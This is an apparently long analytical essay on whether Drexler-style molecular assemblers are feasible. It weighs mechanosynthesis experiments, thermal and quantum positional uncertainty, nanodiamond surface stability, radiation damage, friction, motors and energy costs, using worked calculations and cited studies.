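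The chance of completing a sequence falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a 100-step sequence will succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. On bare silicon, where the rate was 54%, even a five-step sequence would succeed only about once in 20 attempts, and the team found that it could rarely aim for longer ones.

A record of 163 successes in 163 trials does not rule out a true failure rate as high as 1.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a job of 100 steps would fail five times out of six. The longest run of silicon removals the team shows is about ten atoms long.

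The telescoping arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. To have an even chance of placing them all correctly, a builder could make no more than about one error per 5.8 million placements. The best-tested carbon reaction fails about once in 15 trials, so its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 400,000. Placing atoms in pairs would only halve the improvement needed. An arm could probably work with a few atoms missing from its interior, but nobody has worked out how many errors it could tolerate.

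Builders don't need such reliability in a single attempt if they can find and fix mistakes. With perfect inspection and repair after every step, a 100-step job with a 93% success rate per step would take only about 108 attempts. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics organisation, makes a similar point and adds that being able to image the site after each reaction is the beginning of a system for inspection and repair.

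Experimenters have already shown a few repairs. When the redesigned tool knocked a silicon atom loose but left it on the surface, the team found the atom and removed it with another tool. Experimenters can also sometimes move a misplaced dangling bond to the other atom of its dimer. The 2017 method of putting hydrogen back could in principle undo the nine failures in which the carbon-placing tool removed a hydrogen atom, though nobody has tried it in this apparatus. MacLean and colleagues suggest that electron pulses might move a carbon pair that has settled in the wrong position.

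The eleven unexplained features, about 3% of the trials, are a harder problem because nobody can plan a repair without knowing what went wrong. If every other error were fixed and these alone were fatal, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about 4% of the time. Inspection must also be very reliable. If it missed one failure in 1,000, an arm of four million atoms built one atom at a time would contain about 260 hidden mistakes.

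A builder can also avoid repairs by making small pieces and throwing away the bad ones. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a piece that takes ten steps comes out right nearly half the time. Making ten good pieces takes about 210 steps, compared with 142,000 for building the object in one go and checking it only at the end. But someone would then have to detach the pieces and join them, and the structures made so far are bonded to the silicon they were built on.

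No law of nature sets the failure rate at 7%, and the difference between bare and prepared silicon shows how much a better design can change it. Designers do not yet know whether they can make every reaction a machine needs reliable enough, or every likely error reversible. Measuring such reliability would be another practical obstacle. Showing with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 5.8 million attempts would take about 17 million consecutive successes.

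### Which claims the experiments support

The experiments establish that position can direct single reactions, the first of the five claims about assemblers. A molecular tool can remove a chosen atom or deliver carbon to a chosen site without electric current or heat. In the CBN conference abstract *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues call such controlled reactions "not achievable by any other known method". Electrons can make the same carbon pairs from acetylene, but only where the acetylene happens to land.

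They also partly meet a challenge Moriarty set in 2005. IEEE Spectrum quotes his complaint that nobody had carried out even the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off diamond. CBN has done this on silicon, where the bond to hydrogen is weaker and the surface is much easier to prepare. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on diamond.

The second claim, that repeated reactions can build three-dimensional covalent structures, has only early support. The four-carbon chain is some evidence for it, because new carbon bonded to carbon that the team had already placed. But the chain then lies down across the trough, and nobody has built a second layer on top of it. The tools can also perform only a few reactions, namely delivering carbon pairs and removing hydrogen and silicon. Biostasis reports that the company's next step is to place carbon groups that carry hydrogen. These groups have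 two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way round they land.

No one has tested the third claim, that such a machine could copy itself. Each tool delivers one load, and the experimenters then switch to a new molecule that chemists made in a flask. They have not built a tool at the building site, or even reloaded a used one there, which an assembler would have to do after every step.

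In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure by mechanosynthesis. That is still true for covalent solids, but his own group may be among the closest to doing it with metal. Alonso Perez and colleagues loaded a tip with copper by pressing it into a copper surface, then set atoms down one at a time to build a compact triangle of three. Pushing atoms together sideways had only produced a straight line, so the result depended on the direction of approach. When they lowered the tip directly over an atom already in place, it pushed that atom aside, so they had to aim slightly off centre. They also report "tentative evidence" that a fourth atom can sit on top of the triangle, which would make a pyramid, the smallest three-dimensional structure that atoms can form.

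## Thermal motion, quantum uncertainty and the stability of small parts

CBN's researchers placed their carbon at 4 K, where atoms hardly move. A factory at room temperature would have to do the same work with tools that shake constantly. Biostasis' *Brownian motion and nanotechnology* describes this scale as one where "objects simply cannot stand still". Every part in every proposed assembler would move this way, but the motion rules out building by position only if the parts move too far.

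### How far heat moves a tip

An arm holds its tip in place much as a spring holds a weight. Moving the tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½k_s x², where k_s is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m). At temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the average value of x², which statisticians call the variance:

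σ² = kT / k_s

The square root, σ, is the positional uncertainty. Along any one direction, the tip spends about two-thirds of its time within this distance of its resting place.

In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) takes 10 N/m as a typical stiffness for diamond-like parts about a nanometre in size. With this stiffness, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.020 nm at 300 K (room temperature), 0.010 nm at 77 K and 0.002 nm at 4 K. At room temperature, the tip typically strays by about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

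Larger excursions are rarer, but a machine that places millions of atoms will meet some of them. On one common face of diamond, neighbouring carbon atoms are 0.25 nm apart. Suppose a tool bonds to whichever of two neighbours is nearer when it arrives. It will choose the wrong one if heat has pushed it more than 0.125 nm in that direction, which is about six times σ. Thermal displacements follow a bell curve, so this happens about once in 2.5 billion attempts. The rate depends heavily on stiffness:

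| Stiffness | Uncertainty at 300 K | Chance of choosing the wrong neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 38 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 1 in 140,000 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Achieving Drexler's figure of one misplaced fragment in 10¹⁵ operations would require a stiffness of about 17 N/m in this simple model. Cooling works as well as stiffening, because only the ratio of temperature to stiffness matters. An arm at 77 K is as steady as one nearly four times stiffer at room temperature.

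A tool is more likely to reach the wrong site when sites are closer together. *First-principles calculation study on the stabilities of the (100) and (111) surfaces* (2020), a study of diamond containing a little boron, gives the spacing of the paired atoms on another face as 0.162 nm under a layer of hydrogen and 0.137 nm when bare. A tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m aimed at one atom of a bare pair would be nearer to the other about once in 2,600 attempts. The designer would need a stiffer arm, a colder workspace, or a reaction that uses both atoms of the pair, like the carbon insertion Merkle calculated.

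Stiffness depends on shape as well as material. The bending stiffness of a solid rod fixed at one end rises with the fourth power of its width and falls with the cube of its length. A solid diamond rod as big as the arm in *Nanosystems*, 100 nm long and 30 nm wide, would have a stiffness of about 125 N/m, while a protein rod of the same size would have less than 1 N/m. A real arm has joints and hollow spaces, so it would be softer. Shrinking every dimension of the rod tenfold would also reduce its stiffness tenfold, so a designer cannot shrink an arm indefinitely and keep it steady.

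A part in a perfect vacuum vibrates as much as one in air at the same temperature. Freitas quotes Drexler's explanation that a gas molecule hitting a vibrating part is as likely to take energy from it as to add some. The gas therefore leaves the average size of the vibration unchanged.

Scanning probe microscopes can already image single atoms at room temperature, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* cites an experiment that resolved 0.002 nm. These results refute the claim that nothing can hold a tip steady enough to work with atoms, but they are weaker evidence for assemblers, because the microscope's tip is attached to an instrument many centimetres across. At 4 K, thermal motion would move a tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m by only 0.002 nm, so something else must have made CBN's tool take the wrong hydrogen atom in seven of its first 28 trials.

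### What quantum mechanics adds

Atoms would keep moving even at absolute zero. According to the uncertainty principle, the more narrowly something confines an atom's position, the more widely its momentum must vary. A bonded atom therefore always has some "zero-point" motion. For an atom of mass m on a spring of stiffness k_s, the typical displacement σ₀ is given by

σ₀² = ħ / (2√(k_s m))

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A carbon atom has a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and Freitas gives the stiffness of a carbon–carbon bond as 440 N/m. The displacement is then about 0.004 nm, less than 3% of the bond's length. (Freitas's own figure of 0.015 nm is too high, because he treated an angular frequency as an ordinary one. He still concluded that the effect was modest.)

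For a given spring stiffness, heavier objects have less zero-point motion. If an arm of four million carbon atoms moved as a single block on a 10 N/m spring, its zero-point displacement would be about 0.0002 nm. At room temperature, its thermal displacement would be more than 80 times as large. Adding the zero-point motion of the carbon atom at the tip to the arm's thermal motion raises the total displacement only from 0.0203 to 0.0207 nm.

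People who cite the uncertainty principle against assemblers may be thinking of electrons, which are thousands of times lighter than atoms and spread out over a whole molecule. In a passage from *Engines of Creation* that Finney reproduces, Drexler replies that the heavy nucleus gives an atom as a whole a fairly definite position, and that molecules could not exist otherwise. Rintamaki, who checked this chapter of *Nanosystems*, agreed that heat matters more than quantum effects in stiff parts larger than a nanometre, and thought friction was a bigger worry than either. The uncertainty principle is a physical limit that no designer can escape, but the motion it requires is far too small to prevent a machine from selecting one atom over its neighbour.

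### When the mounting shakes too

Jones accepts these calculations. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he writes that *Nanosystems* sets out the right way to calculate thermal noise but applies it only to the tip of a positioning arm. Showing that the tip can stay within an atom's width of its target is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a working machine has many parts that must fit together, and all of them constantly bend and change size. Simulations made with design software from the company Nanorex showed this wobbling clearly, but the software held certain points of each structure still. Jones points out that in reality the supports "will all be just as wobbly".

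His objection has a simple mathematical form. When several springs are joined end to end, their variances add, so the stiffness k of the whole chain is given by

1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃ + …

A 10 N/m arm on a 10 N/m mounting thus behaves like a single spring of 5 N/m, which raises the error rate from one in 2.5 billion to one in 140,000, as the table above shows. If ten equally stiff parts connected the tool to the workpiece, each would need a stiffness of 100 N/m for the whole chain to reach 10 N/m.

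Freitas and Merkle had already recognised this requirement in 2004, when they called thermal noise "a significant design constraint" and said that everything in the mechanical loop from the tool tip round to the workpiece had to be stiff enough. Drexler and Merkle drew a 2,596-atom device for fine movements, in which eight struts position a small platform. Freitas notes that six would be enough if the struts were perfectly rigid, and that the designers added two for extra stiffness.

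A designer can also shorten the loop. *Nanosystems* discusses self-aligning tips, which settle against the workpiece so that contact helps position them. It also describes mills in which belts and rollers press tools and workpieces together without a long arm. Most of a machine's other movements can be less exact. For example, a gear tooth has to enter the right gap, but an error of 0.03 nm hardly matters if the gap is several atoms wide.

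A reader of Soft Machines pointed to a 2006 study that calculated how accurately the carbon-placing tool had to be positioned at various temperatures. Jones welcomed the study but said it dealt only with uncertainty at the tip. He wanted simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake.

A group at the California Institute of Technology had done something close to this in the 1990s. *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998) modelled every atom in several of Drexler and Merkle's designs. One was a planetary gear, in which small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. It had 3,557 atoms and 12 moving parts and was 4.3 nm across. According to Freitas, the simulated gear worked at its intended speed of less than a billion turns a second. It started at room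 temperature, took a few turns to engage and then ran steadily at about 400 K. At around 100 billion turns a second it became unstable, though it did not fly apart.

The toothed ring wriggled violently at these high speeds because it was thin. Freitas replies that in a real machine it would be part of a larger wall, which would hold it still. That is plausible, since a thick wall is stiffer than a thin ring, but the wall would move too, so a fair test would have to include it. The second version of the gear had 4,235 atoms and was more stable, but it still slipped at the highest speeds. The neon pump moved gas atoms through a housing as intended, but its rotor bent out of shape at both low and high speeds.

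The gear simulations show that a dozen moving parts can work together while all their atoms vibrate. They are weaker evidence that an assembler would work, because it would need far more parts and much finer control where bonds form. No physical law limits the number of parts, and a designer can offset each new source of movement with more stiffness, a lower temperature or a shorter loop. Whether a complete machine can have enough of these at once is an open design question.

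The Caltech group used force fields, which are simplified formulas for the forces between atoms. These formulas assumed a fixed set of bonds, so the simulated gears could bend and slip, but their atoms could not separate and form a different structure. The simulations therefore could not test Jones's other worry about machine parts, that they might change into something else.

### Small parts are mostly surface

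An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, but an atom at the surface has fewer, which leaves it with dangling bonds. In a diamond cube 100 nm wide, about one atom in 200 is at the surface, but in a cube 2 nm wide, more than a quarter are. The gears and bearings in assembler designs are closer in size to the smaller cube.

Jones's first challenge concerns these surface atoms. Designers use software that accepts a structure if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But experiments show that the atoms on clean surfaces almost always rearrange, or "reconstruct", rather than stay where such rules predict. Machine parts have a lot of surface and often contain strained bonds, so Jones doubts that they would keep their designed shapes.

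*Prediction and measurement of the size-dependent stability of fluorescence in diamond* (2009), for example, describes "bucky-diamond", a particle with a diamond core and a partial or complete outer shell of graphite-like carbon. *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Study of Ultrananocrystalline Diamonds* reports measurements on diamond powder whose particles had diamond cores partly covered by a fullerene-like shell. Hydrogen and oxygen had attached to the dangling bonds on the uncovered patches.

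Freitas and Merkle replied to Jones in 2008 that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite "if properly passivated", that is, if other atoms, usually hydrogen, have filled the dangling bonds. *Superior Hardness and Stiffness of Diamond Nanoparticles* (2020) supports them with calculations in which hydrogen-covered particles of 10 to 136 carbon atoms keep almost exactly the structure of ordinary diamond, while bare particles mostly rearrange on a large scale. According to *Edging towards an understanding of CH/CH$_2$ on nano-diamonds* (2021), earlier work found that hydrogen-covered diamonds less than about 1.5 nm in radius have lower energy than flat, graphite-like molecules, so diamond may be the more stable form at this size.

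The shape of a bare particle affects how much it changes. In the calculations of *Carbon on the nanoscale* (2020), some bare particles developed rounded, fullerene-like caps at their corners. Others changed much less, especially those whose sides followed the (110) crystal face. Jones told a reader that he did not expect a limit on the number of atoms in a part, but did expect limits on shapes that depart from simple, compact clusters. Such limits would make gears harder to design, because gears have teeth, holes and thin rims.

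Hydrogen can protect a finished part, but a machine has to remove some of it to add each new piece. *First-principles calculation study on the stabilities of the (100) and (111) surfaces* found that bare surfaces had about 2 eV more energy per surface atom than hydrogen-covered ones, so a stripped face can release a lot of energy by rearranging. However, an assembler doesn't have to strip a whole face. CBN's team exposed only a few silicon atoms at a time, and the surrounding hydrogen-covered surface kept its pattern. They did this on flat silicon at 4 K, and a half-built gear tooth at room temperature would be a harder test.

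The Nanofactory Collaboration also asks whether each rearrangement is regular or random, and whether it can be reversed. On the (111) face of diamond, for example, putting the hydrogen back restores the original pattern. The (110) face is the best-known example of a surface that doesn't reconstruct. Some rearrangements might be harmless, such as one in the handle of a tool, far from its working end. One of Jones's readers suggested that a graphite-like coat could be useful, because it would change the friction and electrical properties of a part. A designer would need to know exactly where and how such a coat forms before relying on it.

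### How long a metastable part would last

Another of Jones's readers argued that atomic precision is impossible because large groups of atoms always rearrange themselves into their lowest-energy form. Diamond is a counterexample because it is metastable, meaning that an energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite, which has lower energy.

The rate at which atoms cross a barrier of height E is their 10¹³ or so vibrations a second multiplied by the chance that any one of them succeeds:

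rate = 10¹³ × e^(−E/kT) per second

The average wait is one divided by this rate. A machine has many places where something might go wrong, and with N equally vulnerable sites the first failure comes N times sooner. At room temperature, the waits are roughly these:

| Barrier | One site | First failure among four million sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 1.8 hours | 1.6 thousandths of a second |
| 1.5 eV | 50,000 years | 5 days |
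| 2 eV | 13 trillion years | 3 million years |

A part with a 1 eV barrier fails too soon to be useful at room temperature, while one with a 2 eV barrier would last nearly a thousand times the age of the universe. Temperature matters as much as the barrier. At 400 K, where the simulated gear settled, a 2 eV barrier lasts only as long as a 1.5 eV barrier does at 300 K, and an arm with four million such sites would have its first failure within a week. Cooling to 77 K would let a barrier of only 0.26 eV last as long as a 1 eV barrier does at room temperature.

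Solid diamond has a large margin of thermal stability. *Nanoscale graphitization and defect evolution in silicon-vacancy center-containing nanodiamonds* (2026) reports heating tiny diamonds under 20,000 atmospheres of pressure while monitoring their structure with X-rays. The particles were still diamond at 1,425 K, and graphite appeared at 1,800 K. If the change took a few minutes, the formula implies a barrier of more than 5 eV. However, the pressure would have helped the diamond survive, and X-rays reveal graphite by the spacing of its stacked layers, so they could easily miss a coat one layer thick. The experiment is good evidence that the cores of small diamonds are durable, but it provides little evidence about their surfaces.

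Strain stores energy in a part and may lower the energy barriers that keep it intact. Drexler and Merkle's largest published bearing, a sleeve of 2,808 atoms bent into a ring 4.8 nm across, stores about 0.24 eV per atom in its strained bonds, by Freitas's figures. The fullerene C₆₀ stores about 0.44 eV per atom and is still stable enough for chemists to store, so strain of this size does not by itself make a structure unstable. But C₆₀ is a closed cage with no edges or dangling bonds, so its durability does not show that a bearing with a rim would be stable. Freitas acknowledged that nobody knew how small such a bearing could be before it became unstable, and that making it larger would reduce the strain.

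Working parts also experience forces that parts at rest do not. Stretching a bond lowers the barrier to breaking it, and rubbing can rearrange a surface. *Role of Characteristic Length Scale in Interface Graphitization-Induced Wear Resistance* (2026) simulated sliding contacts in which friction made the carbon surface graphite-like. Its model of the forces between carbon atoms, trained on quantum calculations, reproduces the rearrangement that experimenters have seen on one face of diamond, but the Tersoff potential, an older formula used in many carbon simulations, does not. A simulation in which a machine part keeps its shape is therefore reliable only if it models surface chemistry accurately.

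Jones asked for quantum calculations of the most stable form of some actual machine parts, then simulations in which their bonds could break, to show how long the intended form would last. The Nanofactory Collaboration adopted both requests almost unchanged and agreed that force fields alone could not settle the matter. When a reader suggested that 10,000 hours of computing on the carbon-placing tool had answered the challenge, Jones replied that this work had tested one reaction and had not shown that the gears and rotors, or their half-built stages, were stable.

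No barrier is infinitely high, so above absolute zero every metastable part has some chance of decaying, just as every warm tip has some chance of hitting the wrong site. These physical limits keep the rates above zero, but a designer who finds parts with barriers of 2 eV or more can make thermal decay too rare to matter. Which parts have such barriers is an open design question, and the answer will probably differ for a solid block, a thin ring and a gear tooth that is still missing its last few atoms.

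### Damage from radiation

Stiffness, low temperature and high energy barriers give little protection against radiation. By Freitas's figures, an alpha particle from radioactive decay carries about a trillionth of a joule, enough to break 1.7 million carbon–carbon bonds. The particle spreads this energy along its whole track, but a small machine in its path could still lose many bonds at once.

Such hits are rare because the machines are small. Following Drexler, Freitas estimates that a well-designed machine of one cubic micrometre, with many billions of atoms, could have a failure rate as low as several percent a year, mostly from background radiation. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Natural background radiation delivers about a thousandth of a joule per kilogram each year, or about 22 electronvolts (eV) to a cubic micrometre of diamond. A fast electron crossing the machine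 deposits several hundred eV, so a crossing must happen only about once every 20 years on average. If every crossing causes a failure, about 5% of the machines fail each year.

Smaller structures are less likely to suffer radiation damage. In an article in the Foresight Institute archives, Merkle calculated that a perfect graphite casing with tens of millions of atoms would very seldom fail from background radiation. Freitas and Merkle conclude that the designer of a small assembler can ignore radiation, but that a large enough machine will need ways to detect and correct errors. Thick shielding would reduce the damage but not eliminate it, because some cosmic rays penetrate deep underground and ordinary materials contain traces of radioactive atoms.

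A nanofactory would have to tolerate constant losses. Making a kilogram in under three hours would take 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each took up a cubic micrometre, about eight million would fail every second. The factory would still lose only 5% of its capacity in a year, provided that broken devices did not jam the ones around them. A single machine that could copy itself in 10,000 seconds, the doubling time in *Nanosystems*, would have about one chance in 60,000 of being hit before it finished.

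## Friction, waste heat and contamination

Even if a factory's parts hold their shape and position, they must slide past one another, something must drive them, and the workspace must stay clean while raw materials come in and products go out. These are the third, fourth and fifth of the six challenges Jones posed on his blog, Soft Machines.

### How sliding turns into heat

Friction turns the orderly motion of a machine part into random vibration. *Friction and energy dissipation at the atomic scale* (Singer, 1994) explains how, using a model in which a single atom hangs on a spring from an upper surface while a row of fixed atoms slides past underneath. If the forces between the hanging atom and the row are strong, the atom sticks in one place as the spring stretches, then snaps to the next. The energy in the spring becomes vibration, which spreads into the solid as heat.

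If the forces are weak, the atom never snaps. It resists the motion as it climbs over each atom below, then assists it equally on the way down. The forces cancel over a full cycle, so very slow sliding dissipates no energy.

A simple calculation shows where one behaviour gives way to the other. Suppose a part must cross an energy barrier U each time it advances by one atomic spacing a. If the energy rises and falls as a sine wave, the part slides without snapping as long as the stiffness of its mounting exceeds

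k = 2π²U / a²

With a spacing of 0.25 nm and a stiffness of 10 N/m, the barrier can be as high as 0.2 eV. The stiffness that keeps a tool on target therefore also helps reduce friction.

The size of the barrier depends on how the two surfaces fit together. Two egg cartons lock when their bumps line up, but slide easily when one is turned. Similarly, when two crystal surfaces have different atomic spacings, or one is rotated relative to the other, some atoms climb energy barriers while others descend them, and most of the forces cancel. Physicists call this structural superlubricity.

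A moving part still loses some energy, because the thermal vibrations of its atoms scatter off the moving boundary and slow it down. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on such losses, which also covers the sound waves that moving parts emit and the heat from squeezing atoms closer together. Jones describes all this as energy leaking out of the motion that drives the machine and into other vibrations. Real bonds don't stretch like perfect springs, which would let each vibration keep its own energy, so the vibrations exchange energy and the leak never stops completely.

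### Were Drexler's friction estimates too low?

Jones accepts that clean diamond should have very low friction by everyday standards, especially if the two surfaces don't line up. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations, he found them "much too low". An assembler would have a large internal surface area and run at high power, so even modest friction could heat it enough to make its parts less stable.

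The simulations he cites are by Judith Harrison and colleagues, who modelled two hydrogen-covered diamond faces sliding past each other at 50 to 100 metres per second. Singer reports the friction coefficient, the friction force divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. In the direction where hydrogen atoms met head-on, the coefficient was almost zero under light loads but rose to 0.4 at about 150,000 atmospheres. In another direction, the atoms zigzagged between each other's rows, and friction was about ten times lower. Replacing just two hydrogen atoms with methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens, removed that advantage, so a small flaw in a part's coating could greatly increase friction.

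At 30,000 atmospheres, the coefficient of friction rose from 0.15 at room temperature to 0.4 near absolute zero, where the hydrogen atoms had too little thermal motion to get around each other. Cooling a machine to steady its arms might therefore increase friction.

Harrison's group pressed together two identical faces in alignment, which is close to the worst arrangement for friction. Their results are good evidence against low estimates for surfaces like these, but little evidence about surfaces that don't match. A more recent calculation by Pacini, Kajita and colleagues (2025), *Velocity dependence of kinetic friction by multi-scale Quantum Mechanics/Green's Function molecular dynamics*, also gives lower figures. It used quantum mechanics for the sliding atoms and let their vibrations escape into a solid of unlimited depth. Under 50,000 atmospheres, two fully hydrogen-covered diamond faces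 had a coefficient of friction of 0.03 at 51 metres per second and 0.02 at 290. Friction fell at the higher speed because the surfaces had no time to stick and snap. With half the hydrogen missing, friction was higher and no longer fell with speed.

### What experimenters have measured

The best evidence for very low friction comes from graphite. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, made nearly flawless graphite squares up to 0.2 mm wide and set them on graphite at an angle. A square 0.1 mm wide, under a load of half a newton, slid with a friction force of only about five millionths of a newton, and increasing the load hardly changed this force. The paper reports a friction coefficient of about two millionths, based on how much friction rises as the load rises. Dividing the total friction by the total load gives about ten millionths.

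When the experimenters rotated a square so that the two crystals lined up, the square locked and their apparatus could not move it. A designer would have to keep sliding parts from rotating into alignment.

Low friction doesn't always require such clean conditions. *Persistent incommensurate amorphous/crystalline meta-interfaces enable engineering-grade superlubricity* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.009 for coated steel in humid air. But the sliding left loose powder in grooves cut into the steel. Such powder is acceptable in an engine but not in a machine whose design specifies the position of every atom.

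Electrons can add to the losses. In *On-Device Control of Electronic Friction*, Yu, Bian and colleagues (2025) slid graphite over molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor. They used voltage and pressure to separate friction due to electrons from friction due to vibrations, and found that the two were about equal. Electronic friction was insignificant when graphite slid on graphite, which conducts well, or on boron nitride, an insulator. Designers can therefore avoid most electronic friction by choosing suitable materials.

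The table compares friction per unit area, in kilopascals (kPa):

| Surfaces | Evidence | Speed | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite on graphite, at an angle | Experiment | 10 micrometres per second | 0.5 kPa |
| Graphite on molybdenum disulfide, 0.1 mm square | Experiment | 10 micrometres per second | 0.15 kPa |
| Graphite on molybdenum disulfide, microscopic | Experiment | 4 micrometres per second | 14 kPa from vibrations, 10–20 kPa from electrons |
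| Matching diamond faces covered with hydrogen | Simulation | 51 metres per second | 150,000 kPa |

A nanofactory's friction losses would vary enormously across this range. Suppose the 5 × 10¹⁵ devices needed to make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds each have one sliding surface of 100 square nanometres that travels 200 nm per operation. Together they would lose about 50 watts to friction at 0.5 kPa and 15 million watts at 150,000 kPa.

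Neither figure is a forecast, because no sensible designer would press matching faces together so hard, and the graphite figure is too optimistic. The parts in this example move at an average of 0.2 metres per second, 20,000 times faster than Han's squares. Smaller contacts also have more friction per unit area. When Han and colleagues made the contact area 100 times larger, the friction force grew only about sixfold.

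Edges are probably the main reason. Yu and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the vibrational friction in their device to them. *When Is Structural Lubricity Load Independent* (2026) compares a contact with edges to one without, and finds that friction per unit area is orders of magnitude lower in the edge-free contact, where it is also proportional to speed.

A round bearing has far less edge than a flat slider, because its surface closes on itself. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated one carbon nanotube turning inside another at room temperature. They also simulated a joint with no sliding surfaces, which nobody can make yet. In this joint, a diamond rotor hangs in a housing from a short carbon chain at each end and turns about the bonds in the chains. It had 1/120 the drag of the nanotubes, but the rotor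 slowed so little during the simulation that Hogg and colleagues had to infer the drag from random fluctuations in its spin.

Even the nanotubes would waste little power at moderate speeds. If each of the 5 × 10¹⁵ devices had one such bearing turning a million times a second, the simulated drag implies a total loss of about 0.6 milliwatts. Drag is proportional to speed, so the power lost grows with the square of the speed and would reach about 570 watts at a billion turns a second.

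The evidence on gears is less encouraging. In the 2005 Nottingham debate published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, John Storrs Hall of Nanorex said that a simulated planetary gear could be more than 90% efficient. At 90% efficiency each, a chain of ten gears would deliver only about 35% of the input power. Hall also reported that the shafts twisted and rang like a bell. He expected engineers to damp the ringing as they do in electrical circuits, but damping turns the motion into heat.

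No physical law sets a minimum friction that would stop an assembler from working. Slower motion, mismatched surfaces and better bearings all reduce the loss. Jones was right that the estimates in *Nanosystems* needed checking against newer work, and the friction of a complete machine remains an open design question. That friction will affect how fast the machine can run much more than whether it can run at all.

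### The motor that nobody has worked out

*Nanosystems* proposes an electrostatic motor, which Jones compares to a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. In the generator, a motor drives a belt that carries charge up to a metal dome. In Drexler's motor, a rotor picks up charge on one side, an electric field pulls the charged part round, and the rotor gives up the charge on the other side.

Jones calls Drexler's motor design ingenious but says that Drexler gives only a broad outline of it. The rotor gains charge through electrical contact between materials that hold electrons with different strengths. Drexler does not specify these materials, and any metal among them might have an unstable surface. If the contacts touched, they would probably stick, so the electrons have to cross a small gap by quantum tunnelling. The current across the gap falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nm, so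 the motor needs very precise positioning.

Thermal motion would not necessarily stop the motor from working. At a stiffness of 10 N/m, it typically displaces an electrode by 0.02 nm, which changes the current by a factor of about 1.6. The charge on the rotor would vary from turn to turn, but the variations would average out over many turns. A displacement of 0.1 nm would be more serious. Jones is right to ask for a design that specifies every atom, followed by a simulation to test it.

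The power claimed for these motors is a separate problem. Rintamaki reprints Drexler's figures of more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre (a billion watts per cubic centimetre) for converting electrical power to mechanical power, and about 100,000 watts for cooling a cubic centimetre of machinery. At a billion watts per cubic centimetre, a motor that was 99% efficient would produce ten million watts of heat in each cubic centimetre, a hundred times what the cooling could remove. Such motors running at full power could therefore fill at most 1% of the machine's volume, even if nothing else in it gave off heat.

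An assembler doesn't need this particular motor. One of Jones's readers suggested an electrostatic device that flips a lever between two positions, and another suggested driving the first machines with lasers. *Nanosystems* itself considers powering simpler systems with sound waves from outside. Cells already contain working rotary motors, so physics allows motors of this size. The remaining objection is that nobody has designed a suitable one for a dry, stiff machine.

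### What it costs to put atoms in place

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Imagine a memory cell as a box containing one molecule, which represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. To reset the cell to 0 without knowing what it holds, a piston has to squeeze the molecule into the left half. Halving the space at a constant temperature T takes work of at least

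E = kT ln 2

and all of it ends up as heat. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 3 zeptojoules (zJ). Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument in 1961.

The minimum energy loss from erasing a bit is a true physical limit, but it applies only to steps that destroy information. According to Rintamaki, Drexler lists logic gates that lose less than 1 zJ when they switch. That is below the minimum for erasing a bit, so the gates can achieve it only if they preserve the information in their inputs. Moving an atom from one place to another has no such minimum loss, because the move need not erase anything.

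In practice a machine will lose much more. Suppose it loses 5 eV each time it places a pair of carbon atoms, which is about what it takes to pull the germanium tool away from its load. This is about 280 times the cost of erasing a bit. The cost of a kilogram of carbon is then easy to work out:

- A kilogram contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs.
- Each pair costs 5 eV, which is 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.
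- The total is 20 million joules (20 megajoules), or about 5.6 kilowatt-hours.
- Spread over 10,000 seconds, this comes to 2 kilowatts, about the power of an electric kettle.

Erasing 100 bits per pair in the control system would add at least 7 megajoules. A machine that lost ten times as much energy at every step would need 20 kilowatts to work at the same speed, which would be expensive but possible.

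The 5 eV could also be lower. When a tool breaks away suddenly, the energy stored in the strained bonds turns into vibration, as in Singer's model of friction. A tool that let go smoothly might recover some of that energy.

If all 20 megajoules of heat stayed in the product, they would heat a kilogram of diamond by thousands of degrees, so the nanofactory has to remove the heat. If each device takes up a cubic micrometre, the devices fill five litres, and each cubic centimetre has to shed only 0.4 watts. Drexler's cooling figure is 250,000 times higher, so cooling could be adequate even if his figure is far too optimistic. Freitas and Merkle expect a primitive nanofactory to use a lot of energy, and describe cooling it with a fluid that carries tiny capsules of ice. Removing 2 kilowatts this way would melt about six grams of ice a second.

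Cooling a factory would solve many of the problems with thermal motion, but it would make manufacturing by the kilogram expensive. A refrigerator that pumps heat from a workspace at temperature T₁ to a room at T₂ needs at least (T₂ − T₁)/T₁ joules of work for each joule it removes. Removing 2 kilowatts of heat takes at least 5.8 kilowatts of power at 77 K, and about 150 kilowatts at the 4 K of the CBN experiments. Real refrigerators need several times more.

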